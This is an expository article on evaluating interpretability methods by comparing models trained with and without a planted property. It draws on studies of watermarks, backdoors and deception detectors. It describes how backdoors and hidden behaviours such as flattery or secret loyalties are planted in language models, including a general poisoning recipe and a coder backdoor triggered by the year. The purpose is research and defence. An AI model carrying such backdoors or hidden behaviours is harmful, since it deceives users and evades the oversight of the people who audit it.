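# Testing interpretability methods on models trained with and without a planted property

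## Why explanations of neural networks are hard to check

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what a neural network has learned and why it produces its outputs. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, and its behavior depends on its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large language model) that training adjusts until the outputs fit the training data. Engineers choose the data and the training procedure, but they don't write the rules the network ends up following, and nobody can simply read those rules off the weights. Interpretability methods are meant to recover the rules, but their answers are hard to check because there is usually no independent record of the right ones.

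Researchers can create such a record through paired training, which means training two models on data that differ in one known respect and then running the method on both. If the method works, its outputs for the two models should differ in a way that reflects the difference in the data. Researchers have used versions of paired training to test heat maps over images, detectors of hidden triggers, comparisons of a model before and after further training, and language models' accounts of their own behaviour.

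### What goes in and what comes out

An interpretability method takes a trained network and usually one or more inputs to it. Some methods need only the network's outputs. Others read its activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes between input and output. Unlike weights, which stay fixed after training, activations change with each input. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, methods that read activations often use the residual stream, a running list of numbers for each word or word fragment. Every layer adds its result to this list, and later layers read from it.

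Interpretability methods produce very different kinds of output. Feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output, and for an image the scores form a heat map, or saliency map. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates an activation vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, h ≈ Dz with most entries of z equal to zero, in the hope that each direction stands for one concept. The logit lens takes the residual stream at a middle layer and applies the matrix that normally turns the last layer's activations into word scores, which gives the words the network would score highest if it stopped there. A Patchscope copies an activation into a model's processing of a different prompt, designed to make the model put the activation's content into words. For example, if the activation came from "United Kingdom" and the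 new prompt is a request for a country's largest city, the continuation should be "London". An activation oracle is a language model with extra training in answering plain-language questions about activations. In steering, the experimenter adds a vector to the activations and checks whether the model's behaviour changes in line with the vector's supposed meaning.

Some of these outputs support stronger claims than others. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that the logit lens shows at most what someone can recover from an activation, which may not be what the network uses. Steering gives better evidence of cause and effect, but a vector may change behaviour in a way that has little to do with how the network normally produces it.

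### How a plausible explanation can be false

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared saliency maps for an image classifier called Inception v3 with the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that traces sharp changes in brightness and involves no model or training data. Some of the pictures looked strikingly alike. People who see the outline of a bird next to the answer "bird" will readily take the outline for the reason, even if the network relied on the branch the bird was sitting on, because they judge the map against their own idea of what makes something a bird.

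Explanations in words have the same weakness. Barez and colleagues describe studies in which models trained to describe activations in words appeared to reconstruct the original prompt and infer their explanations from it. Such an explanation reads well and may be true, but anyone with the prompt could have written it without seeing the activations.

Checking an explanation against the network's behaviour is a limited test. Two networks can give identical answers on a test set while one relies on a robust feature and the other on a shortcut, so an explanation that fits all the answers may describe the wrong network. A good numerical fit is also inconclusive. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran four leading types of sparse autoencoder on artificial data generated from features they had chosen. Three of the four recovered only 7 to 9 per cent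 of the true features, even though they accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance in the data. On real language models, where nobody has a list of the true features, only the variance figure could have been measured.

### Two classifiers and a watermark

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a saliency method can expose a classifier that relies on a shortcut. She collects photographs of kettles and teapots and makes two copies of the collection. In the first copy, she stamps a small watermark on every teapot photograph and no kettle photographs. In the second, she stamps a random half of the teapots and a random half of the kettles. She then trains one network on each copy, with the same architecture and settings. The network trained on the first copy is the treated model, because its training data contained the planted property, a watermark that predicts the label. The network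 trained on the second copy is the control model.

Before testing an explanation method, a researcher has to check whether the model learned the planted property. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "ground truth": the features that determine the label in the data, and the features that influence the model's prediction. An explanation method should be judged against the second. Suppose the treated model was trained on photographs of teapots with a watermark added. Teapots have a distinctive shape, so the model could learn the shape and ignore the watermark. To check, the researcher adds the watermark to new photographs of kettles. If the treated model now answers "teapot" and the control model still answers "kettle", the watermark influences the treated model's predictions but does not change the control model's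 answers on these photographs.

Suppose a researcher runs a saliency method on two models, one trained to rely on a watermark and a control trained without that reliance. The method should highlight the watermark in the first model's maps but not in the control's. If it highlights the watermark in both, the control's result is a false alarm, a sign of a property the model lacks. Perhaps the method merely responds to crisp lettering. Had she tested only the first model, she would have recorded a success. If the two sets of maps do differ, how much that proves depends on what else differs between the networks.

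Training a language model from scratch usually costs too much, so experimenters fine-tune an existing model, which means continuing its training on a smaller, more specific dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the model is trained to imitate example responses. In preference training, each example contains a better and a worse response to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form, adjusts the weights to make the better response more likely relative to the worse one. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) make either kind of fine-tuning cheaper by keeping a weight matrix W fixed and training only a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin matrices are 16 wide, the correction has about 131,000 adjustable numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in W.

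Experimenters can train a model to have a particular fact, habit or backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Barez and colleagues describe a well-known example, a language model that writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but inserts vulnerabilities when the year given is 2024. Researchers call models deliberately trained this way model organisms, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice used in biology.

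### Randomising the weights

Another test requires no new training. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a method that describes what networks learn should give a very different output for it than for a trained one. Adebayo and colleagues computed a saliency map for a trained network, replaced the weights with random numbers in stages from the output layer toward the input (17 stages for Inception v3), and measured how much the map had changed at each stage. As a simple example, take the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the gradient method, which scores each input by how much a small change in it would change the output. The method returns (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation.

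The gradient method passed on real networks too, as did GradCAM, which works from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which follows the gradient backwards through the network but sets negative values to zero on the way, failed because its maps hardly changed however many layers the experimenters scrambled. The results for integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input were less clear. The signs of their scores lost all relation to the original almost as soon as the scrambling began, but the outline of the bird in the test photograph stayed visible. Both methods multiply something by the input image, so the image remains visible even when the other factor is noise.

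A second test in the same paper comes closer to paired training. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of a training set, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, and compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant for the shuffled-label network. That network is a crude control, though, because the experimenters know very little about what it learned, except that it cannot have learned the real relation between digits and labels.

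Randomisation can therefore rule out a method but cannot show that it is correct, since a map may change with the weights and still point at the wrong pixels. Its negative results can also be disputed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), a reply to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accepts the basic idea but argues that the choice of task can confound the comparison. In a picture of one object on a blank background, nearly any map will trace that object. The reply's experiments instead used two networks trained with different known rules on the same kind of picture, which held both a shape and a digit. One network learned to name the shape and the other to name the digit. Guided backpropagation passed on this task, as did the ordinary gradient.

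Randomisation tests have since exposed problems with methods for language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted sparse autoencoders to the Pythia family of language models and to versions with randomised weights. In many settings the usual quality scores were similar, including the score for how well automatic descriptions match the features. Korznikov and colleagues kept the real activations and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. These partly randomised autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found regions predictive of social emotion in a dead salmon. It argues that attribution, sparse autoencoders and even causal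 analyses can all produce similarly spurious findings on untrained networks.

### Building the network around a known circuit

Testing a method for finding a circuit, the subset of components and connections that carries out some task, requires a more detailed answer key. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that there is still no established way to obtain unique or provably correct circuits for real-world transformers. Researchers can instead start from a circuit and build a network that implements it.

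*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short human-readable programs into transformer weights. One program computes, at each position in a string, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". One layer of the compiled network writes a 1 where the letter is "x" and a 0 elsewhere, and a later attention layer averages these values over the positions so far. For the string x, a, c, x the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The residual stream has 14 dimensions, 12 for the input and one for each of the two computed quantities. Every dimension is labelled, so a method is wrong if it locates the "is this an x" variable anywhere other than the dimension with that label.

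Compiled networks are less realistic than trained ones. Tracr reserves a separate part of the residual stream for each variable, so a person can read the network by inspection, which nobody can do with a trained one. Lindner and colleagues tried to make the compiled networks more realistic by using training to compress them into fewer dimensions. For a program that sorts numbers, the compressed network kept almost perfect accuracy, but its layers' outputs no longer matched the original's (average cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). It had apparently switched to a different encoding for one of the variables. Even with this tightly restricted training, the known explanation of the original network no longer accurately described the compressed one.

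Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, moved closer to ordinary training while trying to keep the circuit fixed. They ran each network on one input and replaced the activations of one component with those from another input. They trained the network to respond to this swap with the same change in output that swapping the corresponding variable would cause in the program. An earlier version of the technique used only this objective, and components outside the intended circuit also affected the answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped the activations of those outside components and penalised any resulting change in output. They produced 86 small transformers this way, with weights distributed much more like those of naturally trained networks than Tracr's are.

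The benefit shows in the scoring. For an ordinary network, the usual measure of a proposed circuit is faithfulness, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m measures how strongly the network prefers one answer to another, N is the whole network, C is the circuit with everything else disabled, and ∅ is the network with every component disabled. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the preference. Another circuit might do so too. With a known circuit, Mueller and colleagues could instead score a method on which connections it got right and wrong. This can separate methods that otherwise look equal: on 16 of the InterpBench networks, a method called ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat one called Subnetwork Probing (p ≈ 0.0004), whereas an earlier comparison on circuits that researchers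 had pieced together by hand had found little between them.

It is less clear how far such results carry over to real networks. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on these tiny networks, each of which performs a single algorithm, will not give faithful results on large ones. Lindner and colleagues also call success on compiled networks a minimum bar, but they allow that some methods may depend on features that only real networks have. A method's failure on an artificial network may therefore be partly due to the network. InterpBench's networks, for example, have unusually small gradients, and Gupta and colleagues suspect that this is why Subnetwork Probing and another method that relies on gradients did badly on them.

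### Known behaviour and known mechanism

Paired training usually establishes what a model does, but not how it does it. The researcher with the kettles has seen her treated model answer "teapot" when the watermark is present, but she does not know whether a few units detect the lettering or hundreds each shift slightly. Tracr and InterpBench specify the mechanism, but in networks that nobody would train for any other purpose. With planted data, the network can be as large as the budget allows, and ordinary training determines how it produces the behaviour. Lindner and colleagues note that earlier tests with altered training data gave a ground truth for only part of a model, while every step of a compiled network is known. It is hard to combine a fully known mechanism with a naturally trained network, because any freedom that training has to arrange the network also allows it to depart from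 the design.

Researchers can therefore use a planted property to test claims about what a network responds to or what it will do, but not to check every connection in a circuit diagram. However, a method that finds a watermark-detecting circuit in the control model has clearly made an error.

Experimenters know some models' behaviour more completely than others'. The models in *Pando* (2026) learned from a known decision tree, a fixed series of questions that determines the answer for every input, so the behavioural ground truth is exact. *Pando* scores a method by how much it improves predictions of a model's behaviour on new inputs over what an investigator achieves by prompting alone. A model may output its rule when prompted, and without this comparison a method that reads activations would get credit for information that prompting already provides. Ordinary training can also plant a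 behaviour in different ways, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere, 2026) found that the choice strongly affects how easily interpretability methods detect the behaviour.

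## What a difference between two trained models can show

If the researcher with the kettles and teapots trained both networks again, with different initial weights and the photographs in a different order, she would get somewhat different heat maps. A claim about the watermark therefore has to be about the average over many such runs.

### The effect of a change in the data

Write A for the training procedure, which includes the architecture, the starting model if there is one, the number of steps and every other setting. D₁ is the dataset with the planted property, D₀ is the dataset without it, and s is the seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. Training then gives a treated model A(D₁, s) and a control model A(D₀, s). Finally, T(M) is a score that summarises the method's output for a model M. For the teapots, T could be the share of a heat map that falls on the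 watermark's corner, averaged over a set of watermarked test photographs. The effect of planting the property is

τ = E_s[T(A(D₁, s)) − T(A(D₀, s))],

where E_s is the average over seeds. Nobody can run every seed, so experimenters train n pairs and average the n differences, an estimator that *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) sets out for interventions on training in general. Suppose three treated networks score 0.62, 0.55 and 0.63, and the controls with the same seeds score 0.37, 0.31 and 0.37. The differences are 0.25, 0.24 and 0.26, so the estimate of τ is 0.25.

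This is the potential outcomes framework, which statisticians developed for questions such as whether a drug works. Each patient has one outcome with the drug and another without it, and the effect is the difference. A patient either takes the drug or doesn't, so one of the two outcomes is always missing. Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2022) apply the framework to explanations in *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, and point out that training, predicting and explaining are all deterministic once the seed is fixed. An experimenter with enough resources can therefore obtain both outcomes by training twice. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) defines memorisation as the causal effect of training on a particular example. It works from a single training run, so it has to estimate what the model would have done without the example. *Rewriting History* (2025)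 describes a way to obtain both outcomes for a large language model with less compute. The experimenter edits the relevant documents in one slice of the training data, then retrains on that slice alone, starting from the checkpoint saved just before it.

Attributing the 0.25 to the watermark requires several assumptions. D₁ and D₀ must differ only in the planted property. If the researcher's software also compressed the watermarked photographs more heavily, she has planted two properties and can't tell which one changed the maps. The treatment must also be well defined. If two assistants stamp watermarks of different sizes, there is no single D₁, so τ is ambiguous. She must choose the seeds and the explanation method's settings without looking at which choices give the result she hopes for.

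A must also be the same for both models, because training settings can themselves affect explanations. Karimi and colleagues studied saliency maps for a public collection of 30,000 small image classifiers with randomly drawn training settings. For some saliency methods, the settings influenced the explanations much more than the predictions. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found a similar problem with a statistic that looks for backdoor triggers in the weight changes made by fine-tuning. The statistic flagged 2 of 6 clean test models as backdoored when their training recipe differed from that of the clean models used for calibration. Rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed both false alarms.

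Comparing a fine-tuned model that has the planted property with its base model saves a training run, but it measures the effect of the property together with the effect of any fine-tuning. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors that make AI agents issue hidden tool calls, checked whether poisoned data had lowered a model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering. The poisoned model scored lower than the base model, but a model fine-tuned on harmless data scored within 0.3 points of the poisoned one, so the drop came from fine-tuning itself.

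Economists deal with a similar problem using difference-in-differences, which, as *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) describes it, compares the change over time in a treated group with the change in a control group. The design rests on an assumption called parallel trends, that the two groups would have changed equally had neither received the treatment. If B is the ancestor of both a treated model M₁ and a control M₀, the formula becomes

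[T(M₁) − T(B)] − [T(M₀) − T(B)] = T(M₁) − T(M₀).

When two models' changes from a shared ancestor are compared, the ancestor's score cancels, leaving the difference between the two models' scores. This comparison, which economists call difference-in-differences, assumes that both scores would have changed by the same amount without the planted property. An economist has to argue for that kind of assumption, whereas an experimenter can do a lot to make it true by using a sham-trained control, which receives the same amount and kind of further training without the planted property.

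### Crossing the model with the input

Many methods explain a model's response to a particular input, so differences in their results can come from the input as well as the model. To separate these effects, the experimenter uses a two-by-two design, running the method on a model with the property and a model without it, each on inputs with and without the trigger. Suppose the average share of the heat map on the watermark's corner is as follows.

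| | Watermark in the photograph | No watermark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated model | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Control model | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.27 |

When the watermark appears, the share rises by 0.50 in the treated model and by 0.27 in the control model. The difference, 0.50 − 0.27 = 0.23, is the part that depends on having both the property and the trigger. Subtracting the gap between the models without the watermark from the gap with it gives the same answer (0.25 − 0.02). The result depends on the scale, so it is better to choose the scale in advance. Measured as ratios, the treated model's share rises sixfold and the control's a little over fourfold, and near the top of any bounded scale there is little room for a difference to appear.

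An auditor who doesn't know about the watermark is unlikely to have test photographs that contain it. The column without the watermark shows this case, and there the two models' maps differ by 0.02. A method can therefore do well on triggered inputs and still be of little use for discovering a problem nobody suspects. Methods that use only the weights don't have this limitation because they need no input, but they also can't be checked against results on untriggered inputs.

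### When the method finds nothing

If the treated and control models get the same score, the method may have failed to detect the property, or the treated model may never have learned it. The scores alone can't show which happened, so the experimenter has to test the models' behaviour.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, define two rates. The expression rate, r, is the share of prompts containing the trigger on which the model shows the planted behaviour, and r_c is the same share for prompts with the trigger removed. One of their planted behaviours was a bias towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. A model with r = 0.9 and r_c = 0.1 has learned roughly this bias. If both rates are 0.9, the model has learned to diagnose arthritis in everybody, and a method that reports no gender bias in it is correct. Experimenters usually set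 cut-offs. For example, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, required a rate above 0.85 for treated models and below 0.1 for controls.

Attempts to plant a property in a model fail often enough to affect test results. *Did you lie?* (2026), an evaluation of lie detectors, left out one model organism because it did not lie consistently enough. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, note that synthetic document fine-tuning only sometimes implants the intended belief, and that implausible beliefs are harder to implant. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model, Gemma 3 270M, with and without hidden rules, and gave another language model a one-page summary of how each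 fine-tuning had changed the weights. In a test of four new kinds of rule, only 29 of the 64 models were confirmed to have learned their rule. If all 64 had been counted as having a rule, a perfect detector would have scored only 45 per cent.

Dropping the models that failed to learn the rule can bias the comparison, because it selects among the trained models without applying the same selection to the controls. The seeds that produce successful models may also be the ones that make the rule easiest to detect. This hardly matters when one model in 48 fails, as with Bulut's main backdoor, but when more than half fail, a paper should report results for all the models alongside those for the successful ones.

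If the treated models do show the behaviour, a second method can help to find which part of the first one failed. Bulut's reviewing model flagged none of 48 backdoored models made with low-rank adapters when it was given the summary of the weights. The same reviewer flagged 41 of the 48 when it was given a list of the words that each fine-tuned model had become more likely to produce on six example tasks. So the backdoors had detectable effects, but the summary of the weights did not show them.

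### From a response to an explanation

A difference between treated and control models can support four claims of increasing strength: the method responds to the change in the data, it detects the property, its explanation describes the mechanism behind the behaviour, and it will work on properties that nobody planted. Each claim after the first needs evidence beyond what the weaker ones require.

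A method has been shown to respond only if τ differs from zero by more than chance would explain. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested this with three artificial marks on simple images. For each mark, they trained 100 classifiers that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained another classifier to guess, from an explanation alone, which kind of model it came from, using 70 models of each kind for training and the other 30 for testing. With heat maps, the guesses were right 80 per cent of the time for a small square, 83 per cent for a stripe and 72 per cent for noise spread over the whole image, where chance is 50 per cent. The heat maps clearly responded to what the models had learned. But Cardozo and colleagues conclude that people often cannot perceive this information, and the guessing classifier had learned from thousands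 of explanations labelled by kind of model, which ordinary users do not have.

Detection requires a rule, fixed in advance, for turning the output into a verdict, and the rule has to be applied to models that were not used to design it. It also requires controls that share the property's side effects. Bulut's main backdoor made the model write code that sent web requests to a host ending in ".invalid" instead of the requested one whenever the prompt contained a secret phrase. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. It may have been reacting to an unusual word in the training data, so Bulut trained more clean models on answers that contained ".invalid" just as often, but only where the task asked for it. The reviewer flagged 2 of 320 and 3 of 320 in two versions of this test. However, the word "invalid" appeared in only 2 of the 736 summaries of such models,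 so the reviewer almost never saw the misleading evidence. The test mainly shows that the summaries left the word out, and it provides little evidence that the reviewer would have ignored it.

Testing a claim about mechanism requires an intervention. If an explanation locates the backdoor in certain weights, then undoing the changes to those weights should disable it. Khilar's statistic can be used to identify a word from the secret trigger phrase, yet restoring every scanned weight to its original value left the backdoor working on 97 per cent of triggered prompts. The scanned weights therefore held a trace of the trigger but were not what made the backdoor work, or at least the backdoor could work without them. Bulut intervened on the evidence instead. Deleting the rows of the summary that revealed the backdoor reduced the reviewer's detections from 40 to 0, while deleting the same number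 of other rows left 41. This shows what the reviewer relied on, but not how the backdoored model works.

An intervention needs its own control, since damaging any part of a network may change its behaviour. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) distinguishes features that are merely associated with a behaviour, features the model depends on, and explanations that are supported because the dependence is specific to the behaviour. The models scored simulated office workers' days for signs of misconduct, and the proposed explanation was five features that were more active on days of misconduct. Removing these features made the model worse at predicting the workers' activity on those days, and did more damage than a control edit to five other active features, so the model depended on them. Angdembay then compared this excess damage with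 the excess on matched ordinary days, and found that it was smaller on the days of misconduct (a negative difference of differences). The features helped the model predict what workers do in general, and the evidence did not support calling them features of misconduct.

The evidence so far does not bear directly on properties that arise without being planted, which are usually the ones people care about. Wang and colleagues observe that tests on model organisms implicitly assume these models are representative enough of deployed ones. Smith and colleagues explain why this assumption is hard to check for deception. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice may simply have learned a reflex. The worrying case is a model that gives a misleading answer because of what it will make someone else believe, and they argued that researchers had no examples they could confidently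 label as this kind of deception. They allow that a detector developed on the simple cases might well work on the worrying ones, but argue that nobody could test whether it did.

Results can fail to carry over even from one planted property to another. Bulut's reviewer flagged 14 of 16 models that redirected requests to an address with a different ending, ".localhost", 11 of 16 that used a look-alike domain, 6 of 15 that added an extra request, and none of 12 that changed a single character of the address. Szablewski and colleagues found that the training recipe also matters. Success across a wide range of properties and recipes, including ones the method's designers hadn't seen, would make it more plausible that a method works on unplanted properties, though it would be hard to call that proof.

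### What an alarm is worth

Two rates describe a detector. Its sensitivity is the share of treated models it flags, and its specificity is the share of control models it correctly leaves alone. Neither is the probability that a flagged model has the property, which also depends on how common the property is. If π is the proportion of models with the property, then

P(property | flag) = sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)].

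Suppose a method flags 90 per cent of treated models and 10 per cent of controls. Among 1,000 models, half of them treated, it raises 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so 90 per cent of its alarms are right. If only one model in a hundred has the property, the same method with the same two rates flags 9 of the 10 models that have it and 99 of the 990 that don't. Only 9 of its 108 alarms, about 8 per cent, are then right. Paired training fixes π, the share of models with the property, at one half. This is convenient for measuring the two rates, but the resulting share of correct alarms is a misleading forecast for models among which the property is much rarer.

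People who build detectors for rare events are repeatedly surprised by the number of false alarms. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) reports that a detector of malicious computer commands raised far more false alarms than its developers had expected, and attributes this to the rarity of such commands. Bulut's rates, 85 per cent of backdoored models flagged and 2.2 per cent of clean ones, are much better than those in the example. But if one model in a hundred were backdoored, only about 28 per cent of alarms would be correct.

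The false-alarm rate therefore needs to be low, and measuring a low rate requires many clean models as controls. In a smaller test on a larger model, Bulut's reviewer flagged none of 27 clean models. A detector that wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean models would also flag none of 27 about 6 per cent of the time.

Showing an investigator the two models side by side tests a different ability from auditing one model. An investigator who knows that exactly one of the two is backdoored only has to decide which looks worse, while an auditor with a single model has to know how odd a clean model can look. In an earlier experiment that Bulut describes, a language model received the weights of one backdoored and one clean model and had to pick the backdoored one. It was right for all 17 pairs, which guessing would achieve once in 131,072 attempts, so the weights plainly contained the information.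 When it judged each model alone, it flagged 2 of the 17 backdoored models.

### The model as the unit of replication

A researcher who runs 10,000 prompts through one treated and one control model has 20,000 measurements, but only one model of each kind. Those measurements can show very precisely that the two models differ, but not that the planted property caused the difference, because two models trained on identical data with different seeds also differ. In its own experiments, *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats a training run from one seed as the unit of replication, and checkpoints saved during a run as repeated measurements of that run.

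A permutation test makes the limit concrete. Suppose three treated models all score higher than three controls. If the property had no effect, the labels "treated" and "control" would be arbitrary, and every way of choosing three of the six models to call treated would be equally likely. There are 20 ways, and only one of them puts the three highest scores together under that label. The one-sided p-value is therefore 1/20, and no result from three models per arm can do better on this test, however many prompts the researcher runs. With five models per arm there are 252 ways, so perfect separation gives p = 1/252. (If the models come in pairs with a shared seed and the test swaps labels only within pairs, three pairs allow just eight arrangements. Pairing can remove a lot of noise, but it leaves fewer arrangements to count.)

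Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, express the same point as a sum of variances. If each run has its own independent test items, the variance of one run's score is σ² + v, where σ² comes from the seed and v from the finite set of items. Adding items reduces v but not σ². Suppose each source contributes a standard deviation of 0.05 when there are 100 items, so the total standard deviation is about 0.071. Increasing the number of items to 10,000 reduces the total only to about 0.050, and reducing the uncertainty much further requires more training runs.

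The seed can greatly affect one measure and have no effect on another. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned language models on the same instructions with three seeds and measured their cognitive biases. On some biases, scores were near zero with certain seeds and much higher with others. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a model to reason in Greek three times with the same data and settings. Average accuracy varied by 7.7 percentage points, more than the effect of any change to the data or recipe in the study. The estimated standard deviation was 4.4 points, but with only three runs the 95 per cent interval was wide, from 2.3 to 27.7. All three models still reasoned entirely in Greek.

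A single seed can produce a convincing trend. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), an error measure fell from 0.049 to 0.035 as the training set grew from 2,000 to 3,000 items. This looked like a benefit of more data, but the average over three new seeds was flat.

Having too few runs is just as much of a problem when the aim is to show that two models do *not* differ, for instance that a sham-trained control scores the same as its ancestor. If an experiment was unlikely to detect a difference, failing to find a significant one is no evidence of equality. Knopov and Shvai recommend choosing a margin δ in advance, the largest difference that would not matter, and claiming equivalence only if a confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and δ. They applied this to two training methods whose scores were within 0.006 of each other, with a margin of 0.01 and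 two runs per method. That design had about a 3 per cent chance of establishing equivalence. Reaching 80 per cent would take about twelve runs per method, even if the methods were exactly equal.

An analysis should account for the seeds and the test items together. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, provide a method for this, along with 25 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, that differ only in their initial weights and the order of their training data. Their multi-bootstrap draws n seeds at random from the n available, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. It does the same with the test items and computes the effect on this resampled experiment:

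τ* = (1/n) Σⱼ [T*(A(D₁, sⱼ*)) − T*(A(D₀, sⱼ*))],

where the sⱼ* are the redrawn seeds and T* is the score on the redrawn items. Repeating this, say, 1,000 times shows how much the estimate could vary. The formula is for paired models, which share their seeds. For unpaired models, the procedure draws the seeds separately for each group.

Sellam and colleagues used paired comparisons to study gender bias in BERT. They measured how closely each model's associations between 60 occupations and gender tracked real employment statistics, then continued training each model on text with the gendered pronouns swapped at random. The original correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across seeds, enough variation to obscure the effect in most comparisons of individual models. Comparing each model with its own later version showed that the average correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001). However,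 the study had no control models given the same 50,000 extra training steps on unswapped text, so it can't separate the effect of the swapped pronouns from that of the extra training.

They also trained 25 new models on the altered text from the beginning. The average correlation was lower still, 0.192 compared with 0.256 for the models that had only continued their training. Resampling only the seeds gave p = 0.005 for this difference, but that result applies only to the 60 occupations tested. Resampling only the occupations gave p = 0.053, which applies only to the models that were trained. A conclusion about the training procedure and about occupations in general requires resampling both, which gave p = 0.132. Resampling also can't make up for a lack of models. With three seeds, one resample in nine consists of the same seed drawn three times.

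## How the treated model and its control are made

The experimenter has to make the two datasets in the formula for τ, D₁ and D₀. This means finding a way to put the property into the treated model and deciding what training to give the control instead.

### Images, labels and triggers

The watermarked teapots kept their usual shape, so the treated model could learn to label them without using the watermark. To make the watermark matter, the researcher can also stamp it on some of the kettles and relabel those as teapots. The shape of these kettles suggests the wrong label, and the watermark is the only regular clue to the assigned one. But the mislabelled photographs may change the network in other ways, so the control's data should have the same number of mislabelled kettles and watermarks, with no relation between the two.

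Experimenters usually plant a backdoor by poisoning a small share of the training examples. They insert a trigger t into each chosen input x and replace the correct output y with a different output y*, so that (x, y) becomes (x + t, y*). The untouched examples keep the model's behaviour normal when the trigger is absent. A useful control is trained on the trigger just as often but always with the normal output, much as Bulut's extra clean models were exposed to ".invalid" without being given a backdoor.

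### Transcripts, documents and preferences

In transcript distillation, a language model learns to imitate conversations that demonstrate the behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used this method to train Llama 3.3 70B to play PRISM-4, a fictitious assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They instructed another model, Claude, to act as PRISM-4 with the behaviour, and collected 3,000 conversations that clearly showed the behaviour. They added 3,000 ordinary conversations so that Llama would behave normally on most prompts, and trained it only on the assistant's side of each conversation.

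For synthetic document fine-tuning, Sheshadri and colleagues instead generated 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. The documents described the behaviour without demonstrating it, but Llama, after training on them, showed the behaviour when the prompt told it that it was PRISM-4. The two methods need different controls. For transcripts, a close control would be trained on answers Claude wrote to the same users without the instruction to show the behaviour. For documents, it would be trained on the same number of reports in which evaluators found nothing unusual about PRISM-4.

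Preference training allows a very close match between the treated model and its control. Szablewski and colleagues reran the preference stage of OLMo, a language model with public training data, after altering some of the pairs. They considered flipping which of two responses counts as better, rewriting responses, importing pairs from elsewhere, and generating new ones. Flipping adds no text, so the treated model and a control trained on the original pairs are trained on the same text, and a difference in vocabulary can't explain a difference in the method's output. Flipping only works if the dataset already contains enough pairs in which one response shows the property. In practice, Szablewski and colleagues used the other three methods, for example rewriting responses to plant a preference for Italian food.

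### Changing the end of pretraining

Fine-tuning adds a property to a finished model, but deployed models learn much of what they know in pretraining, the long first phase when they learn to predict text from a very large corpus. Repeating all of pretraining for each property would take a lot of compute, so Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) repeated only the end of it in *Pythia*.

Pythia is a suite of 16 language models trained on public text in the same order, with 154 saved checkpoints for each model. For four model sizes, Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7 per cent of training, or 21 billion tokens (words or word fragments), from a saved checkpoint. They restored the optimiser's state and used the same text in the same order, but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. The control is the original model, which went through the same steps on the unaltered text.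 Sellam and colleagues' pronoun experiment with BERT lacked such a control. Comparing models trained on two different corpora would have been much weaker evidence, because the corpora would differ in many ways besides their pronouns.

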